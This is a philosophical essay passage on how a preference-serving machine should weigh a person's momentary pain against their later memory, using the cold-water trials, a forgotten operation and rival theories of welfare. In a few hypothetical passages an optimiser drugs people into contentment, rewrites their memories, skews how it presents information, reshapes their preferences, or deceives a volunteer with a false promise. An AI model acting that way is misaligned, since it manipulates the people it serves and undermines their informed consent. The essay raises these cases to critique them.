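Pettigrew combines values but not beliefs about facts, and he explains this by comparing a person to a group. Everybody in a group wants accurate beliefs, so nobody can object if the decision-maker uses a well-informed estimate of the facts. The other members could object, though, if the decision-maker used only his or her own values.

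His example of Aneri shows how the weights work. She is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values, and police work, which conflicts with them but would probably lead her to adopt the values of the job. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her present self rates conservation at 8 and police work at 3, and that her later self would rate her life at 8 in conservation or 9 in the police. With equal weights, conservation scores 8 and police work 6. Police work scores higher only if her later self gets more than five sixths of the weight.

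The result can also depend on how finely someone describes the options. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, and not adopting has a value of 1. If he describes the outcome as becoming Sophie's parent, adopting has a value of 2. If he distinguishes Sophie as an introvert from Sophie as an extrovert, the value of adopting falls to 0, because his later selves will have different beliefs about her and different preferences. Pettigrew proposes a description that includes everything any of the man's selves will ever care about. For a volunteer who cares how long pain lasts, that description would have to include the seconds he doesn't remember.

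This approach fits the operation reasonably well. The patient can have an opinion before, during and after it about what should happen, and a sum can give each opinion some weight. The approach fits the cold-water trials less well, because the sum would combine a volunteer's rating of a whole trial with a total that an observer calculated from a dial.

### The missing exchange rate

To add these two quantities, someone has to convert one into the other. The long trial contains about 193.5 more point-seconds of pain (points on the dial multiplied by seconds), and its remembered rating is 2.05 points better. Let k be the number of point-seconds that one remembered point is worth. With equal weights, the long trial wins only if

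2.05 × k > 193.5,

which means that k must be more than about 94.

Equal weights have no meaning until someone chooses k, so they are not a neutral starting point. Suppose a designer counts one remembered point as equal to one unit of pain. If the designer measures pain in point-seconds, the long trial's extra pain is 193.5, which outweighs its 2.05-point advantage in memory, and the short trial wins. In point-hours, the same extra pain is only 0.05, so the long trial wins, although nothing about the volunteer has changed.

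Changing the weights has the same effect as changing k. The long trial needs a k above about 283 if experience has three quarters of the weight, and above about 31 if it has one quarter.

Neither judgement provides the rate. The dial compares the pain at different moments, and the later rating compares the trials in memory. The volunteers' choices do not reveal the rate either. Choosing the long trial would imply a k above 94 if the volunteers had knowingly accepted more pain for a better memory, but on average they thought the long trial had caused less discomfort. A machine could ask a volunteer to state a rate, but his answer would be a preference about the trade, given at one particular time, and the machine would still have to decide how far to trust it.

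Deriving k from the discomfort of later recall, as in the earlier calculation, would only apply the first rule over a longer period.

Pettigrew acknowledges that adding values requires a common scale, and he cites Rachael Briggs's argument that even one person's selves may not share one. One method he considers is a zero-one rule, which sets each self's worst option at 0 and its best at 1. In the cold-water case, each trial gets a 0 from one self and a 1 from the other, so the trials tie under equal weights. Because the rule ignores how much each self stands to lose, the operation also ends in a tie, even though one self's stake is an hour of extreme pain and the other's is the memory of mild nausea.

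A conversion rate at least keeps that information. Leaving the patient without an anaesthetic adds 46,800 point-seconds of pain (an hour at 14 instead of an hour at 1) and improves the remembered rating by one point. With equal weights, the machine would withhold the anaesthetic only if k exceeded 46,800. We can reject a rate that high without knowing the exact one. The sum is most useful when the two sides are very unequal, and least useful in close cases such as the cold water.

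Mixing the first two rules keeps the risks of both, because a powerful optimiser would still raise whichever part of the sum was easier to raise. If it could improve memories with a pill, it might raise the remembered score that way and leave the pain untreated. If it were easier to keep people contented with drugs, it would do that instead.

### One person, not two

One objection to Pettigrew's comparison with a group is that a volunteer and his memory are not two people. In the comments on a post by Pollock (2012), a reader points out that Kahneman does not believe anyone literally contains two selves. Someone suggests in reply that there might still be a legitimate ethical conflict between the two selves.

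The objection weakens the case for any particular set of weights. When two people disagree, fairness is a reason to give them both an equal say, and a benefit to one doesn't make up for an injury to the other. Within one life, people accept such trades all the time. Someone who has a tooth out today to avoid toothache next month wrongs nobody. But if fairness between selves is not the issue, it gives no reason for equal weights, and the designer needs another way to choose them.

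The objection is convincing for the cold water, since the volunteer who chose had felt both trials and would also feel the next one. It is less convincing for the operation. The patient on the table has a definite wish for the pain to stop, and the person who agreed to the operation may never remember it. She is the same person throughout, but her earlier decision makes her suffer after she has stopped agreeing to it, and she may reasonably want the machine to give her later protest some weight.

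### The informed preference

Under the fifth rule, the machine follows what people would want after seeing both profiles. This rule handles the cold-water case better than the others do. People who saw a short and a long trial side by side almost always chose the short one, so the volunteer feels less pain, and nobody has to set an exchange rate. The rule also corrects a mistake by the person's own standards, as with Harsanyi's pneumonia patient.

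However, the way the facts are presented makes a big difference. In the early experiment with written discomfort ratings that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants were shown the durations but hardly used them. The side-by-side comparison was also so clear because both options had the same first 60 seconds, and the tourist's choice between the ruins and the sea has no such shared part.

More information would also leave some disagreements unresolved. Kahneman and Pollock both understood exactly what the surgery case involved, but they disagreed about how much forgotten pain matters, so a graph of the pain would probably not have changed either's mind. One tourist may decide that a forgotten trek is pointless, while another still wants to have stood among the ruins. The fifth rule lets each person decide, which seems right for competent adults, but it does not guarantee protection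 for whoever is on the operating table.

The machine also controls the display, so it could sway people's answers even if every fact it gave were true. It could stretch one axis of the graph, describe the nausea vividly and the pain in figures, or stop providing information as soon as the person reaches a convenient answer. The danger is greater if the machine predicts what people would say instead of showing them anything, since they may never discover that the prediction was wrong. Requiring that people see both options, with an independent check on how the machine presents them, would help, but it would be slow, and patients who arrive unconscious can't take part.

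### Preferences about preferences

The sixth rule is to learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about which of their preferences should count or how these may change. This lets people decide how much weight their own memories get. A volunteer who says, "If my memory disagrees with the recording, go by the recording," would get the short trial. One who says, "Give me what I ask for, even if I've misremembered," would get the long one.

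Russell proposes using meta-preferences to deal with changes in what people want. He expects a machine that serves preferences to have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy, but he thinks forbidding all influence would be impossible, since a useful robot in the house will probably change anyone's preferences. He therefore suggests that machines learn which *processes* of change people find acceptable.

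Russell has a good reason for focusing on the processes that change preferences rather than on the preferences that result. If Harriet says she would like to want less cake, she already prefers a future with less cake and needs help acting on that preference. By contrast, someone can expect travelling the world, joining a lively intellectual community or spending time alone in thought to improve their preferences without knowing what the new ones will be. Russell calls such processes *preference-neutral*. He adds that some neutral processes, such as hitting oneself on the head, are undesirable because few people expect them to improve their preferences.

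This rule directly addresses the worst methods that the first two allow. Most people would presumably refuse to let a machine drug them into contentment or rewrite their memories, and the machine would have to respect that. They might make exceptions. For example, a patient could welcome a drug that erases her memory of unavoidable pain but refuse to let a surgeon use it as an excuse to omit the anaesthetic. A rule based only on her memory at the end could not distinguish between these two uses.

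The weakness is that a process may be neutral for the person but not for the machine. Harriet doesn't know how six months of travel will change her. A machine with data on millions of travellers might predict this fairly well, and could choose the itinerary that will make her easiest to please. She has approved of travel, and no single stop is objectionable. To rule this out, the machine would need her views on who plans the journey and why, as well as on travel itself.

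Meta-preferences can also change or conflict. A machine could persuade people to accept more and more kinds of influence, each time with their sincere consent. If their views about acceptable influence differ before and after, we again have to choose between two verdicts. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, notes that philosophers have written at length about what changing preferences mean for rational choice but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy. Anyone applying this rule would need to explain when a person's consent to being changed is still their own.

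The formal work is at an early stage too. Carroll and colleagues' model cannot directly express a preference about how one's preferences change. They suggest letting people's reward functions score the move from one state of mind to another. Kanwal and Tran call their limits meta-preferences, but they chose these limits themselves as reasonable value judgements, and a particular user might reject some. Nobody asked the volunteers whether they wanted to be guided by their memories or by the dial.

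### The six rules and the three cases

The table assumes that the volunteer remembers the long trial as less unpleasant, as most volunteers did, and that the weighted sum gives equal weight to experience and memory.

| Rule | Cold-water trials | Operation, then a drug that erases the memory | Holiday that nobody will remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Short trial | Anaesthetic | By the sea |
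| Memory | Long trial | No anaesthetic | No reason to prefer either |
| Preference at the time of choice | Long trial | What the patient asks for, but she may change her mind during the operation | What the tourist asks for |
| Weighted sum | Long trial only if a remembered point is worth more than about 94 point-seconds | Anaesthetic, unless a remembered point is worth more than 46,800 point-seconds | By the sea |
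| Informed preference | Short trial, almost always | Depends on how much forgotten pain matters to the patient | Depends on whether the tourist values more than pleasure |
| Meta-preferences | Depends on whether the volunteer trusts his memory or the recording | Depends on when the patient accepts losing a memory | Depends on which of their preferences the tourist wants to count |

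## Whether any rule rests on preferences alone

Under Russell's first principle, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. When a person's preferences conflict, the machine needs a rule for choosing between them, and a preferentist has to explain where that rule comes from. If it comes from the person's own preferences, the principle needs no addition. Otherwise the designer has added a value judgement and ought to defend it.

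### The test and the argument

A rule is purely preferentist if only preferences count and only preferences determine which ones count. The claim that preferences matter is a value judgement, but it would be unfair to make a preferentist derive it from a volunteer's wishes. A rule can therefore rely on this judgement and still pass the test, as long as it needs no other value judgement.

The argument that every rule fails goes like this:

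1. In cases like the cold-water trials, one person has conflicting preferences about the same episode, one during it and one looking back.
2. A machine that has to act needs a reason to follow one of them over the other.
3. That reason must be one of the two conflicting preferences, a further preference about which should prevail, or something that is not a preference, such as pleasure, rationality or autonomy.
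4. Neither of the conflicting preferences can settle the matter, because each simply favours its own side.
5. A further preference cannot settle it until something determines who must hold it, and at what time.
6. Anything that is not a preference fails the test.

It would follow that no rule for settling the conflict is purely preferentist.

A machine could choose between the two preferences without a reason by tossing a coin, but somebody would have to judge that they deserve equal chances. Most preferentists would rather deny that there are two preferences, or find one that should take priority.

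### Is a feeling a preference?

One could deny the conflict by saying that the volunteers had only the preference they stated. On this view, the dial recorded how they felt, which is not a preference, so the machine can give them the long trial without choosing between conflicting preferences.

This is hard to reconcile with what the volunteers did. They all took their hands out of the water as soon as the experimenter allowed it, and Russell counts such behaviour as evidence of preferences. Pain seems at least to produce a wish for it to stop. Some philosophers go further and think this wish is what makes a sensation painful.

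Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, pointed out that quenching a thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive feeling in common. He thought pleasures are alike in that people want them while having them. Pains are unwanted while they last, and a pain is worse the more it is unwanted.

Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, tried to state the idea exactly, and he reached his definition by way of cases that defeat simpler versions. A person cleaning a cut may want to feel the sting of the alcohol, but only as a sign that it is working. The sting is not a pleasure, so the desire has to be for the sensation itself. Someone who longs for a cereal they loved as a child may find it sickeningly sweet, so the desire has to last until the sensation arrives. And a person could wish to smell roses while smelling them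 without noticing, so the desire has to be about that very sensation. Heathwood's definition is therefore that

a sensation S is a pleasure at time t if and only if the person wants, at t and for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring at t.

The same is true of pain, with aversion in place of desire. After 75 seconds in the water, a volunteer wants not to be feeling what he is feeling, and the dial shows roughly how strongly he wants this.

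If that is right, the experiencing self's verdict consists of preferences too. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, concluded that the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory are a single theory. In this theory, how well a life goes is

(total strength of satisfied desires) − (total strength of frustrated desires),

where a desire counts as satisfied if the person believes, while having it, that they have what they want. Only desires for things for their own sake count.

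This confirms that the cold-water case is a conflict between preferences. It also removes pleasure from the list of things that are not preferences, so a preferentist could consistently choose the short trial to spare the volunteer pain. The volunteer's request for the long trial has little weight in Heathwood's theory, because nobody wants 90 seconds of cold water for its own sake. He asked for it because he mistakenly thought it was the lesser of two evils.

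However, the volunteer's wishes during the cold-water trial are about sensations. At second 75 he wants one feeling to stop, and he is not comparing a 60-second trial with a 90-second one. Ranking the trials requires combining his wishes, and Heathwood adds them because he considers that the right theory of welfare, not because the volunteer wants them added. The method hardly matters here, since the long trial contains everything unwanted in the short one and more, but it matters a great deal for whole lives, where Parfit rejects addition altogether.

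The theory also implies that a machine should sometimes deceive the person it serves. Heathwood imagines that for most of his life he wants rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before it he starts to want easy listening instead. He thinks it is good for him to believe all along that he will get the music he currently wants, and best for him to get easy listening on the day. By the same reasoning, a machine should promise the volunteer the long trial and then let him take his hand out after 60 seconds. He would be content with the promise, and then glad to be out of the water. Heathwood shows how to revise the theory so that satisfactions based on truth are worth more, but a designer who adopted that revision would be valuing truth whether or not the volunteer cared about it.

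### Objections to Heathwood

Heathwood's account of pleasure requires that a person can want a sensation while having it. Thomas Aquinas held that nobody can want what they already have, and the philosopher L. W. Sumner similarly argued that desires are always about the future. Heathwood answers with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When a neighbour supposes that he would prefer it in the garage, the man replies that he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it. That seems an ordinary use of "want". Even if it weren't, people plainly can be in favour of what they already have, which is all the theory requires.

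Fred Feldman's objection is harder to dismiss. He describes a researcher who makes himself dizzy to study dizziness and gradually comes to want the feeling for its own sake, although it remains unpleasant. Heathwood replies that anyone truly attracted to a sensation for itself must like it, and that other people doubt this only because they would hate the sensation themselves. Heathwood's mother finds vindaloo painful, but that does not show that he gets no pleasure from it. The reply is reasonable for curry, but when applied to the researcher, it comes close to assuming that wanting a feeling for itself and liking it always go together, which Feldman denies.

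Sumner's example is a person who finds pins and needles interesting and is pleased to feel them, though the sensation is not pleasant. Heathwood says that this person has a reason for the desire, namely that the feeling is interesting, and so does not want it purely for its own sake. But a volunteer who wants his hand out of the water can also give a reason: it hurts. If having a reason disqualifies the desire, his pain would not count as pain. Heathwood could answer that "it hurts" merely restates the aversion. Anyone who thinks that people want pain to stop *because* of how it feels will think this answer reverses the order of explanation.

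*Pleasure and Desire*, which draws on work by Carruthers from 2024, offers a rival account in which pleasure and displeasure represent adaptive value and disvalue. A pain is then closer to a measurement than to a wish. These representations need not be conscious, since parts of the brain receive reward signals from the gut about sugar and fat. On this account, a machine that minimised the volunteer's pain would be responding to something other than a preference. It would not follow that the pain matters less. The volunteers still suffered, even though the cold water did them no harm and their pain may have exaggerated the danger.

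A preferentist can accept that there is a conflict without settling what pain is, because both accounts allow that people in pain normally want it to stop. The difference between the accounts matters for deciding whether a machine that follows the dial is still following preferences.

### Correcting a mistake

A preferentist could instead follow Harsanyi, who holds that people's choices fail to express their true preferences when those choices rest on false information, or on the "ignorance or neglect" of something important. An informed preference therefore requires having the relevant facts and making full use of them. He also excludes *spurious* preferences, such as a compulsive hand-washer's preference for washing again, or a taste that someone has talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

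On this view, a machine that gives the volunteer the short trial is correcting a mistake on his behalf, as a doctor does by giving the pneumonia patient the medicine that works, rather than siding with one self against the other. Harsanyi even lets people's own preferences settle some questions of weight. He holds that a person's informed preferences must decide how much that person's pleasure should count when it is based on a false belief, and this answer rests on preferences alone.

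Harsanyi's account fits many of the volunteers well, since on average they wrongly thought that the long trial had caused less discomfort. If a volunteer wants the trial that hurts less but picks the one that hurts more, the machine can use his own aim to correct his choice. This kind of rationality only requires him to choose suitable means to his own ends, so it adds no new end.

The pneumonia patient differs from the volunteers, though, because he lacked a fact and would have changed his mind on hearing it. Kahneman and colleagues report that most volunteers could correctly answer a question about how long the trials lasted, although only 17 of 32 did so in the original experiment. The volunteers mostly gave the extra 30 seconds no weight, so reading out the times again might not have helped.

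Harsanyi's definition seems to cover this, since it requires people to make full use of what they know, but it is unclear what counts as full use. Suppose two volunteers both know the durations and both choose the long trial. One never thinks about the extra 30 seconds. The other thinks about them carefully and decides that a gentle ending is worth the pain. A preferentist can call the first choice a mistake, because almost everyone agrees that duration matters once somebody points it out, and this volunteer presumably would too. To call the second choice a mistake, the preferentist has to judge that duration deserves more weight than the volunteer gives it, which is a judgement the volunteer does not share.

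Someone must also choose the conditions in which people count as informed. A volunteer looking at both profiles side by side can see that one contains the other. A volunteer with his hand in the water knows how the seventy-fifth second feels, which no graph conveys. A volunteer looking back knows what each trial has left him with. Each has information that the others lack, and no single state of mind combines all of it. Most people would accept the side-by-side view as the right one for the cold water, but that choice does not come from the volunteer's own preferences.

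Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) argues that a system that follows informed preferences has to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it observes, so its method is no longer strictly empirical. This is a difficulty for Russell, whose third principle makes human behaviour the ultimate source of information about preferences. Behaviour can show what people choose under each set of conditions, but not which conditions give the right answer. Gabriel adds that people who are well informed and reason correctly may still want to hurt themselves or others.

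Heathwood calls ideal desires "the deus ex machina of the desire satisfaction literature", because philosophers use them to answer whatever objection comes up. Full information does not guarantee stable desires, and people do not necessarily benefit from getting something they don't want but would want if they were ideal. He suspects that those who rely on ideal desires believe some things are wrong to want, but avoid admitting it because it sounds paternalistic.

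Heathwood prefers to judge bad desires by their consequences. Someone who drinks from a polluted river satisfies a thirst, which is good in itself, and then falls ill, which frustrates many other desires. We can see that the drink was a bad idea without imagining an ideal version of the drinker. This avoids having to choose the right conditions, but it brings back the need to add up desires at different times.

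### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit thought that adding up desires was the wrong approach. A *summative* theory gives each desire a number based on its strength, positive if fulfilled and negative if not, and adds the numbers. A *global* theory counts only preferences about a whole life, or about part of one considered as a whole.

Parfit's main example is an offer to make you an addict. Every morning for the rest of your life, you will wake with an extremely strong desire for an injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes painful if it goes unmet for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, which has no pleasant or unpleasant effects. A summative theory implies that the offer benefits you, because fulfilling thousands of strong desires outweighs frustrating your milder wish not to be an addict. Parfit finds this implausible. You would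 rather not become addicted, and once addicted you would rather be cured. He thinks these global preferences should determine whether the offer benefits you.

A machine that counted fulfilled desires would have a reason to make people this offer. A simple fix is to ignore any desire that the person would prefer not to have, which resembles letting a meta-preference overrule the preferences below it. Parfit shows that this rule fails, because it implies that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain has a strong desire not to be in that state, but would prefer not to have that desire, because without it the state would not be painful. The rule would therefore ignore the desire.

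His argument is about wishing to be free of a desire, not about asking other people to disregard it. A volunteer may ask others to ignore what he wants while he is in the water without wishing that he wanted nothing. The example still gives designers a reason to avoid a general rule that higher-level preferences cancel lower-level ones, because some of the desires people would most like to lose are among those that matter most.

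Global preferences look like a better candidate, but under Parfit's theory, taken literally, most volunteers would get 30 more seconds of pain. A global preference is about part of a life considered as a whole, and a choice between two whole trials fits that description. Most volunteers therefore had a global preference for the long trial, and their wish to get out at second 75 was a local one.

Parfit's reason for trusting global preferences suggests that we should not trust the volunteers'. He says that we can ignore the addict's morning desires because "you have already considered these desires in forming your global preference." The volunteers compared two overall impressions that left out how long the pain lasted, so they had not fully considered their local preferences. A preferentist can keep Parfit's approach by giving authority only to global preferences that take local ones into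 account, but this again raises the question of how much account is enough.

The two theories also disagree about very long lives. Parfit would choose fifty years of great happiness, achievement and love over an indefinitely long life that is only just worth living, even though enough barely good days would eventually add up to more. The long life does not contain the fifty excellent years, so he can prefer the short one without thinking that good days make a life worse. In the James Dean effect, by contrast, people rated a wonderful life as worse when it had some extra, mildly pleasant years. But somebody who forgot about duration would make the same choice as Parfit, and a machine could not infer from the choice alone whether it came from his reasoning or from neglect of duration.

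Parfit chose the global theory because it gives more plausible answers in cases like these. That is a respectable way to choose a theory of welfare, but it means his judgement, rather than the addict's or the volunteer's, decides which preferences count.

### When must a person hold the deciding preference?

Some people could settle the conflict for themselves. Suppose a volunteer says before, during and after the trials that the machine should always go by the dial. His answer is the same each time, so nobody has to choose which moment's answer to follow. He may still feel, looking back, that he would like the long trial again, but his instruction is to go by the dial anyway. A machine that obeys him comes about as close as possible to passing the test. The argument therefore shows only that a designer cannot count on preferences to settle the conflict for everyone.

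Many people would give different answers at different times, and the kind of machine they live with may shape their answer. After a year with a machine, they might be equally glad of it whether it plans around their memories or their momentary feelings.

Parfit illustrates this pattern with a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*. If he would regret neither choice, and not regretting a choice proves it was better, then each evening was better than the other, which is a contradiction. He proposes comparing how glad he would be in each case. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading gave him the better evening.

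Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, considers the opposite pattern, a person who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. He concludes, among other things, that we can disregard the attitude a person would have towards a life they were not living when judging what is prudent. So neither the married person's wish to be single nor the single person's wish to be married would count.

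Both proposals are sensible, and a machine could use either when people's views about it depend on how it has treated them. But Parfit's comparison requires a common scale for gladness in two different lives, and Bykvist's lesson is a principle about which attitudes matter. The person making the decision may not have accepted either, and may feel that their envy of single people is very relevant.

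### Now for then

The British philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A *now-for-now* preference is held now about the present, a *then-for-then* preference will be held later about that later time, and a *now-for-then* preference is held now about a later time. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that we should always have an overriding preference now for maximising the satisfaction of the first two kinds. Under this requirement, now-for-then preferences do not count independently.

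This would remove the conflict over the cold water. A volunteer in a warm, dry room who asks for the long trial is expressing a now-for-then preference. His wish at second 75 to get out will be a then-for-then preference, so only that wish counts. The surgical patient would get her anaesthetic even if she had agreed beforehand to do without it. Freud could go without painkillers for as long as he still wanted a clear head, but a refusal he had signed a month earlier would lose its force if he changed his mind.

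Hare's rule is not circular, because it favours the wish the volunteer has in the water for its timing, whatever the wish is for. But the volunteer might not accept that reason. Hare says that people *should* have this overriding preference, and for someone who does, the rule rests on preferences alone. Someone like Kahneman, who would accept the operation and forget it, apparently does not have it, and a machine that followed Hare would overrule him. Hajdin remarks that the requirement can easily appear ad hoc.

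Hare had another principle that might make the requirement less arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought moral reflection generates a universalised prudence, in which I weigh other people's preferences as if they were my own. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, sets out the step on which this depends. If I fully know what I would prefer in some hypothetical situation, I must now have a preference about that situation with the same direction and strength. For example, if a driver fully grasps how strongly a cyclist objects to having a bicycle moved, he must now object just as strongly to its being moved in the hypothetical case where he is the cyclist.

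The principle implies that a volunteer who fully knew how much he would want to get out at second 75 would already want, just as strongly, not to be there then. No philosopher would have to rank his later wish above his present one, because knowing about the later wish would be enough to give him a matching one now. This is the most promising way I can see for preferences alone to settle the conflict.

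Rabinowicz doubts that the principle holds without exceptions. If I had a sadist's character, I would want to cause pain, but knowing this does not make me want my sadistic self to succeed. He suggests that the principle may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about what "I" means. This exception does not justify ignoring the volunteer, since there is nothing corrupt about wanting to get out of painfully cold water.

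Rabinowicz also discusses a gap in Hare's argument. The driver's wish to move the bicycle concerns the actual situation, while his new aversion concerns an imaginary one in which he is the cyclist. These preferences do not conflict, so it is unclear why he should balance them. The gap matters less for the volunteer, who really will be in the water and whose preferences both concern the same 30 seconds. Hare's reasoning therefore works better within one life than between two people.

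It is hard to say what it takes to "fully know" an experience. The volunteers had felt the cold only minutes before, and most of them still chose more of it. Hare would have to say that they no longer fully knew what it was like. That may be true, but it would probably be true of almost everyone who chooses from memory. The preferences that settled the conflict would then belong to an idealised person rather than to any real person a machine deals with. Even that idealised person would have to weigh the aversion against any wish for a better memory. That requires an exchange rate between the two, and neither verdict provides one.

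### Interests, values and roles

If preferences are not enough without other values, a designer could start with those values. Gabriel considers aligning AI with people's interests, meaning what is objectively good for them, such as health, security, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. He thinks people disagree less about these goods than about what it is rational to want. This approach also helps when people who have had few opportunities have learned to want very little, a problem that using informed preferences may not solve.

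Appealing to interests gives less guidance about the cold-water volunteers. The water is harmless, so autonomy is the only good on this list clearly at stake, and it favours giving them what they ask for. A designer who adds freedom from pain to the list has a reason to choose the short trial, but must weigh it against autonomy. Interests are more useful for colonoscopy, where a gentler memory might bring a patient back for an examination that finds a cancer. The patient's health is then a reason to extend the procedure, and that reason doesn't depend on either self's verdict.

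Gabriel favours alignment with moral principles, which can combine a person's instructions with limits on what a machine may do. He thinks the main task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which doesn't require identifying the true moral theory first. In the cold-water case, such a principle might be that a machine must tell people when a recording contradicts their memory and then let them choose. Kahneman and Pollock could both accept this principle without agreeing about forgotten pain.

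Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether people have existing preferences for a machine to find. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that preferences change with the context. This plausibly describes the volunteers, who had presumably never compared two such trials until the experimenter asked. They constructed a preference from their memories, and the people who saw two profiles side by side constructed a different one, so it may be a mistake to ask which was the real one.

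They propose instead that an AI system be aligned with standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant, whatever its user prefers at a given moment. They would still allow learning a reward from people's choices in narrow tasks where people are willing to weigh their values against one another.

Under their proposal, different machines could treat the same volunteer differently. A personal assistant that had the dial readings would show them to him before he chose, then do as he asked. A machine running Kahneman's experiment could not explain the two trials in advance without spoiling the study, but it would have to let him stop whenever he wanted. A machine assisting a doctor would not prolong a painful procedure to improve the patient's memory of it unless the patient had agreed. These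 standards specify how each machine must treat the volunteer without implying that one trial is better than the other, which would be harder to agree on.

This approach handles the cold water better than a list of interests does, and it does not require anyone to decide which self is right. It openly relies on values such as honesty and consent, so it fails the preferentist test, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues never meant it to pass. It has more trouble with the forgotten operation. People would negotiate the standards for a surgical machine before they needed an operation or after they had recovered from one, not during one. Those who had taken the drug would not remember the pain, so unless somebody brought recordings of it to the negotiation, the standards could fail to account for it.
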